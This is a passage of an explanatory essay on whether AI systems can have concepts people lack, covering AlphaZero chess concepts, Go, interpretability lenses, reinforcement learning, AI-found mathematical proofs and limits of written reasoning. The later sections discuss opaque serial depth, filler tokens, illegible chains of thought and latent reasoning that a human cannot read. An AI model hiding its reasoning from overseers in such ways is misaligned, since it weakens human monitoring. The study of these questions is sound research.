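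They found such vectors using the search AlphaZero runs before each move. The search produces a line of play that AlphaZero selects and others that it rejects. If AlphaZero selects a line because it promotes some concept, that concept should be more strongly present throughout the selected line than in the rejected ones. Suppose a layer had only three numbers, which were 2, 5 and 1 in the selected line and 2, 1 and 4 in a rejected one. The vector (0, 1, 0) would score the selected line 5 and the rejected line 1, so it fits. A computer looks for the vector that passes many such comparisons with as few nonzero numbers as possible, to keep out irrelevant information. AlphaZero may also select a line because it avoids something bad, in which case the concept should be weaker in the selected line than in the rejected ones.

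This method produces many candidates, and some may be meaningless or already familiar to chess players. Schut and colleagues therefore used two filters.

The novelty filter kept a concept only if its vector contained information found in AlphaZero's games and missing from grandmasters' games. To compare the two sets of games, Schut and colleagues fed 17,184 positions through AlphaZero's network and counted how many independent directions the activations covered. In two of the late layers, AlphaZero's games covered more directions than the human games. By the same count, the positions themselves were less varied in AlphaZero's games, so the difference didn't simply come from more varied positions.

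However, "novel" here means absent from AlphaZero's representations of the games people have played. A grandmaster might understand an idea but never get to use it because good opponents prevent it. So a concept can count as novel even though some people already have it.

The teachability filter tests whether a concept can help another player. The student is an earlier version of AlphaZero that doesn't yet play the relevant moves. Schut and colleagues trained it on positions that illustrate the concept, then tested it on others of the same kind. A random vector shouldn't help the student, so they kept a concept only if the student improved, and most candidates failed.

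One concept that survived involves regrouping pieces across the whole board. In the example position, White's queen and rooks are ready to attack a weakened black king. Most players would capture a pawn with a rook and continue the attack. AlphaZero instead retreats the queen and begins moving its pieces to the other side of the board. This relieves the pressure on the king and gives Black time to respond, but according to Schut and colleagues, it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage.

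In the final test, four of the world's top grandmasters, including former and current world champions, tried puzzles based on the concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Schut and colleagues didn't give them verbal definitions because they found the concepts hard to label without oversimplifying. All four chose AlphaZero's moves more often after studying its solutions than before, and their comments suggested that they understood and appreciated its plans.

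Four people is a very small sample. If each grandmaster had been equally likely to improve or get worse, all four would have improved one time in sixteen. The study also had no comparison group that practised on puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's solutions. The grandmasters may partly have learned what kind of answer to expect, for example that the obvious attacking move is usually wrong in such puzzles. Testing them months later, in positions where they didn't know that a concept applied, would be more convincing.

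Even if the grandmasters did learn the concepts, it isn't clear how foreign these were. Schut and colleagues found that AlphaZero often combines familiar chess ideas in ways that go against traditional principles. They conjecture that people become biased about which ideas are relevant in which positions, while AlphaZero developed its own associations. If so, much of what the grandmasters gained was a better sense of when to use ideas they already had, which fits the evidence from Move 37.

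The teachability filter also restricts what the experiment could find, because it removes anything that another network can't learn from a modest number of examples. Many of the rejected vectors were probably noise, but if AlphaZero has a concept that takes millions of games to acquire, the filter would reject that too. The method also misses concepts that don't correspond to a single direction in the activations, as Schut and colleagues acknowledge. These choices made sense because they wanted to teach people something, but an experiment that selects teachable concepts can show only that people hadn't yet learned them. It can't find a concept that people could never learn. If the grandmasters had failed, poor examples would have been a more likely explanation than a limit of the human mind.

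### What professional Go players learned

Professional Go games show what happened when people had years to study superhuman programs, rather than the short time that the four grandmasters spent with a few puzzles. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman program to estimate the player's chance of winning after each move, and compared it with the chance after the move the program would have chosen. This required the program to generate 58 billion alternative patterns of play.

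Professional play improved little on this measure in the decades before AlphaGo. After AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016, the quality of professionals' moves rose clearly. Players also departed from known sequences more often, and these new moves became more strongly associated with good decisions. Shin and colleagues suggest that the programs encouraged players to leave traditional strategies behind and explore.

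The players may have memorised many of the programs' opening moves, which would raise their scores without giving them any new concept. The measure also rewards moves that a program rates highly, so it favours people who imitate programs. But a memorised sequence stops being useful once the opponent departs from it, so a professional needs some idea of why it works to benefit from it. We can't tell from the study how much of the improvement came from understanding, because it examined only the players' moves and not their reasons for them. It does show that experts can learn a good deal from a machine without verbal explanations.

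### What a language model can put into words

Unlike AlphaZero, language models can talk about what they are doing. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a study by researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, examines which of its internal states a model can report. The title refers to a neuroscience theory that the brain's many specialised processes share a small "workspace" and that we are conscious of whatever is in it. The researchers take no position on whether Claude has any experiences.

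Researchers built a tool called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. For each layer of the model, they measured how a small change in the activations affects the chance of the model writing each token, either immediately or later. Averaging these effects over a thousand texts gives a direction for every token in the vocabulary. If the activations lie strongly along the direction for "spider", the model is disposed to say "spider" if an occasion arises, though it may never say it. The researchers use the term "J-space" for the states they can build from a small number of these directions, typically no more than 25.

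They then tested whether the model uses these states to reason. In one test, they asked it for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it shows up in the lens partway through the network. When the researchers replaced the "spider" direction with the one for "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8. Across 50 questions with an unstated step like this, the same kind of swap produced the answer matching the new word 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in the larger Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

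The lens depends on what the model is likely to say, so changing these directions could be expected to change its answers. The researchers therefore also obtained representations of concepts without using the lens and split each one into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The inside part accounted for only 6% to 7% of the variation. They asked the model to think of, say, a sport and then name it. Swapping the inside part for that of another sport put the new sport among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the much larger outside part did so in only 5%.

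Most of what the model does seems to happen outside the J-space. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage and replaced the "Spanish" direction with the one for "French". The model then identified the passage as French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish, and it could still detect when someone had inserted a French sentence.

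In a broader test, the researchers removed the ten strongest J-space directions at each point in the text over a range of layers. The model answered multiple-choice questions and judged whether a review was positive about as well as before. In the strongest version of the test, it failed nearly all the questions with an unstated step and became much worse at translating and writing sonnets. Anthropic says Claude still interacted normally but lost its higher-order cognitive functions. The researchers acknowledge that they can't predict whether a new task will depend on the J-space.

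One experiment shows that some of what lies outside the J-space can still be put into words. When the model continues a passage with lines of a fixed width, it must track each line's length. No numbers appear in the lens while it does this, and changing the number directions doesn't affect where it ends a line. But if someone asks how long the line is, numbers appear in the lens and the model gives the answer. So the model can use an ordinary concept such as length without having it in the J-space. The researchers also found that the features outside the J-space are mostly low-level ones for syntax and bookkeeping.

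But a concept that people lack would be hard to find with this method. The lens can name only concepts that have a single token in the model's vocabulary. Even "prompt injection", a term for instructions hidden in text that a model reads, appears as two words that a person has to put together. A concept with no name might appear as a strange mixture of tokens, or not at all. Anthropic's researchers report that some lens readings make no sense to them. They don't know whether these are noise, concepts without a one-token name, or meaningful content they have failed to recognise.

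The study therefore supports the claim that these models often use concepts we have words for when they work through an unstated step, and that changing those concepts changes the answer. It doesn't show that they use only such concepts. About 30% of the swaps failed even in the larger models, and the researchers suspect that some failed because the model's own concept didn't match any single word.

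### New words for machine concepts

If people lack a word for a machine's concept, they could try to invent one, as Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) propose in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*. They assume that people and machines have different concepts, and treat explaining a machine as a problem of communication. People need words for the machine's concepts, and words to tell machines exactly what they want. A good new word should be general enough to use in many situations but specific enough to convey something precise. A name for one neuron's activity on one input would be too narrow, while "good" is too vague.

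They also show how to add a word to a language model. They give the model a new token for the word, then use examples to adjust only the list of numbers that represents that token, until prompts containing the word produce the right kind of answer. One of their words lets a user control how long answers are, and another makes the model's answers more varied.

Length and variety are human concepts, so these words mainly help people tell the model what they want. Learning a concept from the model is harder, because its use of a word doesn't show us what the word means. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) made some progress on this in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*. After training a new word, they asked the model to explain it in English, then replaced the word in the prompt with that explanation and checked whether it had the same effect.

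This gives us a way to test whether ordinary language can express a machine's concept. It can if the explanation works as well as the new word and a person can follow it. But the test can mislead if only the machine judges the explanation. Some of the explanations contained what Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues call machine-only synonyms, which are words that people see as unrelated but that have a similar effect on the model. Such an explanation would pass that test even though a person would learn nothing from it.

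If no explanation works, people might still learn the word from examples, as children learn "red". The chess study relied on this, since the grandmasters had no definitions. People improved in both the retinal study and the chess study, so neither found a concept that people could not learn from either definitions or examples.

A new word can also make us think we understand more than we do. Someone can type a machine's word into a prompt and get the kind of answers they expected without knowing what the answers have in common. To have the concept themselves, they would need to recognise new examples without asking the machine, as the ophthalmologists learned to do with photographs of eyes.

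## Does learning from human text hold an AI to human ideas?

AlphaZero found its chess ideas without seeing a human game. Language models, by contrast, first learn to predict text that people wrote. A model that did this perfectly would write what a person would have written, so one might naturally suspect that it can have only the ideas people already have.

David Silver of the AlphaGo team and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, make this suspicion more precise in their essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They argue that a system that imitates human reasoning also inherits human errors. A system trained on the thought of an earlier age would have learned that age's mistaken physics, and our own age presumably has errors too. They want AI systems to learn mainly from their own experience instead.

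In 1770 most chemists believed that a burning substance gives off an invisible ingredient called phlogiston, and a model trained on their books would have explained fire the same way. Chemists also knew that metals gain weight when heated in air, although losing phlogiston should have made them lighter. Some suggested that phlogiston had negative weight, and a model trained to predict what chemists wrote would have predicted correctly by suggesting it too.

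But Antoine Lavoisier learned chemistry from the same books and worked out that burning substances take something from the air. So people can correct errors in the texts they learn from. It helped that Lavoisier could do his own experiments, and that he wanted a theory that fitted the results rather than one his colleagues would have written down. A system that only imitates text has neither advantage, so the ceiling argument applies most strongly to such a system.

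### New ideas or new combinations?

A more sweeping argument is that neural networks can only recombine the ideas they learned from, however we train them. It compares ideas to vectors. However we scale and add (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), the third number will always be 0. In the same way, a network might reach any combination of existing ideas, including some too intricate for people to find, but no idea outside those combinations.

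On this view, people do add new directions. In 1977 Nicaragua opened a school for deaf children, most of whom had used only simple gestures with their families. The teachers failed to teach them lip-reading, but within about ten years the children had created a sign language with its own grammar.

The comparison with vectors is loose, because a network does more to its inputs than stretch and add them. A bigger problem is deciding what counts as a part. If letters and punctuation marks are the parts, every English writer has only recombined them. AlphaZero's plans are all combinations of legal chess moves, but some don't seem to be combinations of strategies that players already knew.

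AlphaZero found those plans by searching through moves. Someone who accepts the argument can reply that no search could find something like a language, because there are far too many possibilities. That may be true, but it only makes new ideas hard for networks to find, and how hard depends on how well the network guides the search.

Human novelty may also be nothing more than recombination. Cardano's strange numbers came from applying a familiar operation, the square root, to familiar negative numbers. Even the Nicaraguan children had gestures to combine and whatever ability for language they were born with. We can find older parts in almost any new idea once we have seen it, so examples like these won't settle the question.

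A fair test would be to remove every trace of an idea from a model's training text and see whether the model came up with it. For example, researchers could train a model only on text from before 1770, give it the chemists' measurements and ask it to explain fire.

If networks can only recombine human ideas, that would support the confinement claim. A person could then have each idea a machine combines, and the whole would most likely be out of reach because of its size, which is a limit in practice rather than in principle.

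### How a model can outplay its teachers

The simplest version of the ceiling argument is that an imitator can never be better than the people it imitates. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Transcendence* by training small language models on human chess games from the website Lichess. The training text contained only the moves and result of each game, not the rules.

Three models were trained only on games between players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500, respectively. The first two reached a rating of about 1500, higher than any player they had learned from.

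They could do this only because of how they picked their moves. A language model gives a probability to each possible next token. If it picks at random according to these probabilities, it plays like a randomly chosen player from among those it learned from. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under some simplifying assumptions, such a model cannot do better than the best of those players. But researchers can make the model favour its most probable choices by lowering a setting called temperature. At a temperature close to zero, it almost always picks the most probable move, which amounts to a vote among the players.

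Suppose three players face three positions, each with ten legal moves, only one of which is right. Each player understands a different position and picks at random in the other two. In any position, the player who understands it always plays the right move, and the other two each play it a tenth of the time. The right move therefore gets 40% of all choices, while each wrong move gets less than 7%. A model that always picks the most popular move will be right in all three positions, although each player is right in only 1.2 of them on average.

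The vote works here because the wrong choices are scattered. Suppose instead that the right move depends on an idea none of the players has. Most of them make the same tempting capture, and 2% play the right move by accident. The model will choose the capture every time, so it will do slightly worse than the players. Move 37 would have lost such a vote by a wide margin, and AlphaGo found it only because it also searched.

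The chess results fit this explanation. The model trained on games by players rated up to 1500 did not become better than the best of those players. Zhang and colleagues think this is because stronger players' choices vary less, and they found less variety in the positions that were common enough to compare. Weak players often know the right kind of move but make different mistakes, which a vote removes, but a vote can't add knowledge that all the players lack. Zhang and colleagues warn that their result is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of human experts.

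So a system that imitates people can become better than any of them, but this doesn't answer Silver and Sutton's argument, because nearly everyone in a given age shares the errors in its physics. Similarly, most chemists in 1770 believed in phlogiston, so a vote among them would have endorsed it.

Still, a language model could arrive at many new ideas by combining what different people know. No person has read more than a tiny fraction of the text a large model learns from. If one specialist knows half of a solution and another in a different field knows the other half, a model that learned from both may be the first to put them together.

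### What reinforcement learning adds

After a language model has learned to imitate text, developers usually train it further with reinforcement learning. In mathematics and programming, they can reward it when a program confirms that its answer is right. AlphaGo Zero went far beyond human play by learning from wins and losses alone, but researchers disagree about whether rewards can do the same for language models.

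Much of the disagreement is about results on pass@k, the number of problems a model solves at least once when it gets k attempts at each. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. So pass@1 measures how reliably a model solves problems, while pass@256 roughly measures how many it can solve at all.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used this measure to compare models before and after reinforcement learning. Researchers call the model before this training the base model. These are the results for a model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on 821 competition problems that were not part of its reinforcement learning:

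| Training steps | Solved in one attempt | Solved in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training made the model much more reliable, but with 256 attempts the base model solved more problems, and its lead grew as training went on. In another comparison, Yue and colleagues gave both models many attempts at 30 problems from a 2024 competition. The base model solved 23, including all 19 that the trained model solved.

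A model that makes hundreds of attempts might sometimes guess the right number. The researchers therefore read the working for the hardest problems the models had solved and found at least one correct line of reasoning for most of them. They saw the same pattern in programming, where a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests.

Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning taught these models to choose better among the lines of reasoning they already had, but did not give them new ones. They think this is because language offers so many more possibilities than Go. A Go program that plays at random against itself still wins some games, so it has something to learn from. A language model that wrote random tokens would almost never solve a mathematics problem. It has to start by imitating, and what it learns that way then determines what it tries.

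Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain why the hardest problems are so little help. In a common training method, the model makes a group of attempts at the same problem, and each attempt gets the score

(its reward − the group's average reward) / the standard deviation of the group's rewards

A right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong answer earns 0. If two of eight attempts are right, the average is 0.25, so the right attempts score about 1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. Training then makes the model more likely to reason as it did in the right attempts. But if all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average and every score is 0 (a tiny constant in the formula prevents division by zero), so the model learns nothing from the problem. If its chance of success is one in a thousand per attempt, all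 eight attempts will be wrong in about 124 of every 125 groups.

Cai and colleagues tried to get round this with a little teaching. They had a model attempt each problem 256 times to find those it solved very rarely or never. In each of three rounds, a teacher model wrote worked solutions to 20 of these problems. The student model learned to imitate them, then went back to reinforcement learning on problems the researchers had chosen to suit its level.

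They did this with five models and three sets of mathematics problems. On average, their method raised pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. So a few dozen examples can help extend a base model's limits. But the new reasoning came partly from a teacher, so the result doesn't show that rewards alone would have been enough. Cai and colleagues also cite more optimistic work, including a study which found that longer and carefully controlled reinforcement learning can expand what a model can solve.

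Yue and colleagues had already found that a small model could solve more problems than its base model after learning to imitate a stronger model's reasoning. This is almost the reverse of what we would expect from the ceiling argument, since imitation added new reasoning and training with rewards did not. But imitation required a teacher model that could already reason in the new way, and there is no such teacher for an idea that nobody has had.

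Neither study provides much evidence about ideas beyond human reach. Both compare trained models with base models rather than with people, on problems that people had already solved. A base model's attempts can also include arguments that no person has written down. The models were small, with at most 32 billion parameters, and Yue and colleagues leave open whether much more reinforcement learning would take a model beyond what its base model can do.

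Better selection may also matter more than it seems to. A correct idea that turns up once in 256 attempts is of little use if nobody can tell which attempt contains it. If a test or a proof checker can identify a correct idea, a system that rarely produces one can still make discoveries.

### New results in mathematics

In AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, a language model suggests changes to a computer program, an automatic test scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting points for further changes. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 grids of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, one fewer than a well-known method from 1969 needs.

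According to Spektrum's *KI-Beweis* (2025), OpenAI announced in November 2025 that GPT-5 had solved ten of Erdős's problems, but the model had reproduced overlooked solutions it found on the internet. Later that month, Harmonic said that its system Aristotle had solved Erdős problem 124, which had been open for more than 30 years. That proof was new, and a proof checker accepted it.

The mathematician Terence Tao then explained why the problem had been so easy. Erdős discussed it in three papers but left out an important condition in two of them. Without that condition, the answer follows from a known result called Brown's criterion. Specialists had missed this for years, and the machine found it using only a method they already had.

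In other cases, an AI uses a known method in an unexpected place. Johannes Schmitt, a Swiss mathematician, reported that GPT-5 had solved an open problem without human help. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5 allegedly solves open math problem without human help*, it used techniques from a different area of algebraic geometry rather than the usual ones. The unit distance proof did this on a larger scale, using number theory already known to specialists to answer a question about points in a plane.

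The most prominent results of 2026 concern two of the Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. One problem is whether the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, allow a smooth flow to break down, with the fluid's speed growing without limit in a finite time.

In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that this can happen. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) says that about 10,000 AI agents, all running on an unreleased model, found the proof in 88 hours, writing about 130 billion tokens. Another model then took 17 more hours to translate the proof into Lean. The Clay Institute had not yet accepted the result when IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* covered the announcement that month.

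The basic strategy came from two people, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). They combine infinitely many layers of flow that each behave well alone but break down together. Each layer needs only a smooth outside force to drive the fluid, but the combined force was too irregular to satisfy the rules of the prize problem.

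OpenAI's proof overcomes this with a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches as it speeds up. Some terms in the equations become enormous, but they cancel so precisely that the force stays smooth. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, still considers Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story.

In this case, the main idea was a known but unpopular method, and the machine supplied a very hard missing step. Most specialists relied on computer simulations and then proved that the errors were small enough, while Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa used no computers and were seen as oddballs. Specialists would probably have voted for the simulations, so the system did more than average their opinions.

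The model's own contribution is harder to judge because OpenAI's staff gave different groups of agents different versions of the question and passed the most useful insights between groups. They also began the project after hearing rumours that someone else had solved two of the prize problems.

The rumours were about Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, who had used AI models to solve a related problem. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had adopted their method. Scientific American reports that OpenAI's proof follows a similar method, but OpenAI says neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release.

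The other result, also from Alpöge, is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. This 1859 conjecture limits how far the number of primes below a given value can stray from a standard estimate. Alpöge developed the proof with Claude and released it on 20 November 2026 as about 17 million lines of Lean.

The next day, the organisations that maintain Lean and its main library, Mathlib, certified that the proof was correct and proved the right statement, as Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports. In December, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Clay Institute had still not decided whether to award the prize. James Maynard, a leading number theorist, noted that no human fully understood the proof yet.

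It is therefore too early to judge how unfamiliar the proof's ideas are, but Alpöge has described the step he finds most surprising. Mathematicians long ago proved a similar statement for function fields, which are number systems built from polynomials. One classic argument uses a polynomial that is zero several times over at each point they want to count. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repeats, so if it is zero ten times over at every point, there can be at most ten points.

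This repetition is called multiplicity, and it is hard to find anything like it for the whole numbers. Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem?* (2026) quotes Alpöge as expecting Claude's substitute to make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". Claude used a long chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that Claude suggested a chain of √X lifts, where X measures the size of the sum over primes that the argument has to control. If X were a trillion, the chain would have about a million lifts.

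On this account, mathematicians already knew both the function field argument and theta lifts, and Claude used one to repair a gap in the other. That is recombination, but nobody would have called it unoriginal if a person had done it. The account comes from an employee of the company that makes Claude, though, and Alpöge admits that he has only a limited grasp of some of the mathematics. Other mathematicians may find less familiar ideas once they have worked through the code. Studying OpenAI's 722 papers should also eventually give them a much better idea of how often AI proofs contain ideas that experts find foreign.

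If Alpöge's description is right, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is better evidence against the necessity claim than the unit distance proof. Mathematicians had tried to prove the hypothesis for more than 160 years, and it would be hard to argue that a team of experts could have done it in the six weeks that Alpöge and Claude took. But this is only one success, and Alpöge chose the general approach, so it doesn't show that Claude can reliably reason at this level.

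The form of the proof also limits how alien it can be. The code depends directly only on Mathlib, so any new concept in it must have a definition that leads back to concepts mathematicians already use. A definition could be too long for anyone to take in, but it can't contain anything that is impossible to write down. This limit applies only to the finished proof. The Lean code doesn't record how Claude found the proof, so we can't tell from it whether Claude relied on concepts that people lack.

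## Does reasoning in words limit what an AI can work out?

OpenAI's agents wrote about 130 billion tokens while producing their Navier–Stokes proof. At each step, the model behind them had to reduce a rich internal state to a single token. This may limit what a model can work out, compared with reasoning in its activations alone.

### How much fits through a token

Suppose a model picks each token from a vocabulary of 200,000. Each token can then carry at most log₂ 200,000 bits, or about 17.6, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. If the model's state at its last layer is a list of 8,192 numbers of 16 bits each, that state can hold 8,192 × 16 = 131,072 bits, and the model would need about 7,400 tokens to write it out in full.

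This comparison makes the loss look much worse than it is. The 131,072 bits are a capacity, and a network may use only a small part of it. More importantly, the model keeps most of its earlier work. Most current language models are transformers, in which each layer can use activations stored from earlier tokens. If a model reading a detective story works out at token 50 that the thief is left-handed, it can still use this at token 500, even if it never writes it down.

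However, not every layer can use every stored result. In *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) describe unwritten computation as "depth-frozen". For example, only layers above the 80th can read what the 80th layer produced, and the model doesn't store the output of its last layer. A result from the last layers can therefore return to the first layer for more processing only through the token the model writes.

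A treasure hunt shows when this matters. Suppose each clue names the place where the next one is hidden, and the model needs one layer to follow each clue. With 100 layers, it can follow 100 clues before it runs out of layers. But if it writes down the name of the place it has reached, it can start again at the first layer and follow another 100. It needs only a token or two to pass on a name, but it would need dozens to pass on a half-finished sudoku.

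### Counting the steps

If we treat each layer as one step, we can count how many steps a 100-layer model can take in sequence before it gives a one-token answer:

| How the model works | Steps in sequence | Longest run of steps with nothing written |
|---|---|---|
| No written working | 100 | 100 |
| 1,000 tokens of written working | 100,100 | 100 |
| Recurrent depth (all layers run 10 times), no written working | 1,000 | 1,000 |
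| Recurrent depth (all layers run 10 times), 1,000 tokens of written working | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 rounds of latent reasoning, each passing the last layer's state back to the first | 100,100 | 100,100 |

An ordinary transformer that writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning before answering runs its layers 1,001 times, once for each token and once for the answer. That gives it about a thousand times as many sequential steps as answering at once. Text may be a narrow channel, but without it the model would have to answer after a single pass of 100 steps.

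*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) gives a more exact version of the last column by counting simple operations, such as adding two numbers, instead of layers. A network can add up 8,192 numbers in 13 rounds by adding them in pairs, then adding the results in pairs, and so on. By this count, Google's open model Gemma 3 27B takes at most 11,662 steps in sequence before it writes a token, and doubling the length of the text adds only 20 steps.

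This kind of depth has grown slowly. Redwood Research's *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* uses a similar measure and finds that no open model with ordinary written reasoning exceeds 17,000. Developers have mostly increased depth by letting models write more.

Other designs would allow much longer reasoning that is never written down. A recurrent neural network carries a running state from each token to the next, so with 100 layers and 1,000 tokens it could have a chain of about 1,100 unwritten steps. If a model could store activations in a lasting memory, work on them further and store the results, the number of layers and tokens would no longer limit the length of that chain.

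### What written steps make possible in theory

Without written steps, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can do no more than a circuit of simple gates whose depth stays the same however long the input is. Such circuits can add and multiply numbers and sort long lists, because they can do many parts of the work at once. The problems they can solve form a weak class called TC<sup>0</sup>, which most theorists believe leaves out many tasks in which each step depends on the one before.

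Suppose we tell a model which of five cups hides a coin, give it a long list of shuffles, and ask where the coin ends up. If the theorists are right, no transformer of fixed depth can do this for lists of every length without writing out intermediate steps. Writing them out makes the task easy, because the model can note the coin's position after each shuffle.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, prove that the range of problems a transformer can solve depends heavily on how many steps it can write. If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, the transformer gains little. If it can grow polynomially, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, which are those an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. In their construction, the text records the steps of a Turing machine, and the transformer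 finds the symbol on a square of the tape by looking back to the last time the machine wrote there.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) reach a similar result with circuits in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*. Each token gives the output of one gate, so T tokens are enough to work through a circuit of T gates. The researchers also trained small transformers on tasks much like the one with the cups, and writing out the steps made the transformers with few layers much more accurate.

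In principle, then, a model that reasons in text could work out anything another model could work out in polynomial time by passing activations around. But it might need many more steps, and the theorems show only that suitable networks exist, not that training would find them.

The proofs also don't require the text to let a human reader understand the reasoning. A record of a Turing machine's steps has lines such as "write 1, move left", and someone could check every line without understanding what the machine was working out, like the person in Searle's Chinese room. The same proofs would work if the tokens were English words that the model used as a private code. So they show that written symbols are enough, but they don't show that reasoning humans could express is enough.

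The measures of depth have a similar gap. In the paper version of *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) count a token as an interpretable step if the model first learned to produce it by imitating material that people can understand, even if later training makes the chain of thought illegible. They chose this rule so that people could calculate a model's depth before training it, but as a result, a low figure doesn't guarantee readable reasoning.

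### Text that helps without saying anything

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) tested whether the words in a model's reasoning matter in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*. They trained a small transformer to decide whether any three items in a list added up to zero, counting only the last digit. A list of 12 items has 220 possible sets of three. The model did worse on longer lists when it had to answer at once, but it solved the problems almost perfectly when it had a row of dots before the answer.

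The dots help because each one gives the network another place to compute. It can check different combinations at different dots, then combine the results in its later layers. But every dot is the same, so a dot can't carry a result back to the first layer. A 100-layer model with 1,000 dots still takes only 100 steps in sequence. If the theorists are right about TC<sup>0</sup>, it couldn't follow the cups through arbitrarily long lists, even if the number of dots grew polynomially with the length of the list.

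Teaching the model to use the dots was difficult and succeeded only when its training also included written solutions whose parts could be computed in parallel.

Filler text also helps a much larger model. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a study published on LessWrong, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on competition mathematics without a chain of thought ("CoT"). Astra solved 77% of the problems. When the researchers added the numbers from 1 to 500, which were irrelevant to the problems, to each question, its score rose by about 12 points. The effect was much smaller on most of their other tests, partly because Astra already had near-perfect scores on several of them.

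So when a chain of thought improves an answer, some of the improvement may come from the extra computation rather than the text's content. This makes it harder to tell how much a model depends on its words. A fair test would compare a real chain of thought with filler of the same length. For a task like the cups, only the real chain of thought should keep working as the list grows.

### Passing on the state instead of a word

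Latent reasoning removes the need to turn each result into a token. The best-known early example is Coconut, which Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues introduced in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024). According to *Latent Thoughts Tuning* (2026), Coconut takes the state from the end of one step and uses it directly as the input to the next. Its developers started with a small model, GPT-2, and written solutions, then gradually replaced the written steps with latent ones. These were the results on three tests:

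| Test | Answering at once | Written working | Coconut |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 16.5% | 42.9% | 34.1% |
| Simple logic (ProntoQA) | 93.8% | 98.8% | 99.8% |
| Logic with many dead ends (ProsQA) | 76.7% | 77.5% | 97.0% |

Coconut used far fewer steps than written working on all three, but it was clearly worse at school mathematics. Its main success was on problems where the model has to find a path through a web of made-up statements such as "every wumpus is a rompus". A model that writes its working has to commit to one statement at a time, and it may not notice a dead end until much later.

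Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025) explain in *Reasoning by Superposition* how a latent step can avoid this. Suppose we have a map of one-way roads and want to know whether we can drive from one town to another. A network can represent each town as a direction in its activations, and a set of towns as the sum of their directions. After one latent step, the state contains every town we can reach by one road, and each further step adds the towns one road farther away.

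They prove that a transformer with two layers can do this in about as many latent steps as there are roads between the two towns furthest apart. In the best result they know of for a transformer of fixed depth using written steps, the number of steps grows with the square of the number of towns. On a map of 1,000 towns where no trip takes more than 10 roads, that means about 10 latent steps, or roughly a million written ones. Someone may still find a method that needs fewer written steps. The network also needs enough numbers in its state to keep the towns distinct.

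The proof describes a task that seems to take far more steps in words, which supports the claim that reasoning in words can be less efficient. But it doesn't support the idea that people couldn't understand the latent thoughts. "By now we could be in any of these 40 towns" is an ordinary thought that we could write down as a list. The network's advantage is that it can pass on the whole list in one step.

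Recurrent depth lets a model do more computation for each token by running some of its layers repeatedly. In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 3.5 billion parameters and only eight distinct layers. Two process the input, four can run as many times as the user likes, and two produce the output. With 32 rounds, the computation passes through 132 layers (2 + 4 × 32 + 2). Extra rounds helped more with hard tasks than with easy ones. On some tests, the model kept improving until it used as much computing power as a model with 50 billion parameters, though this doesn't mean it performed as well as one.

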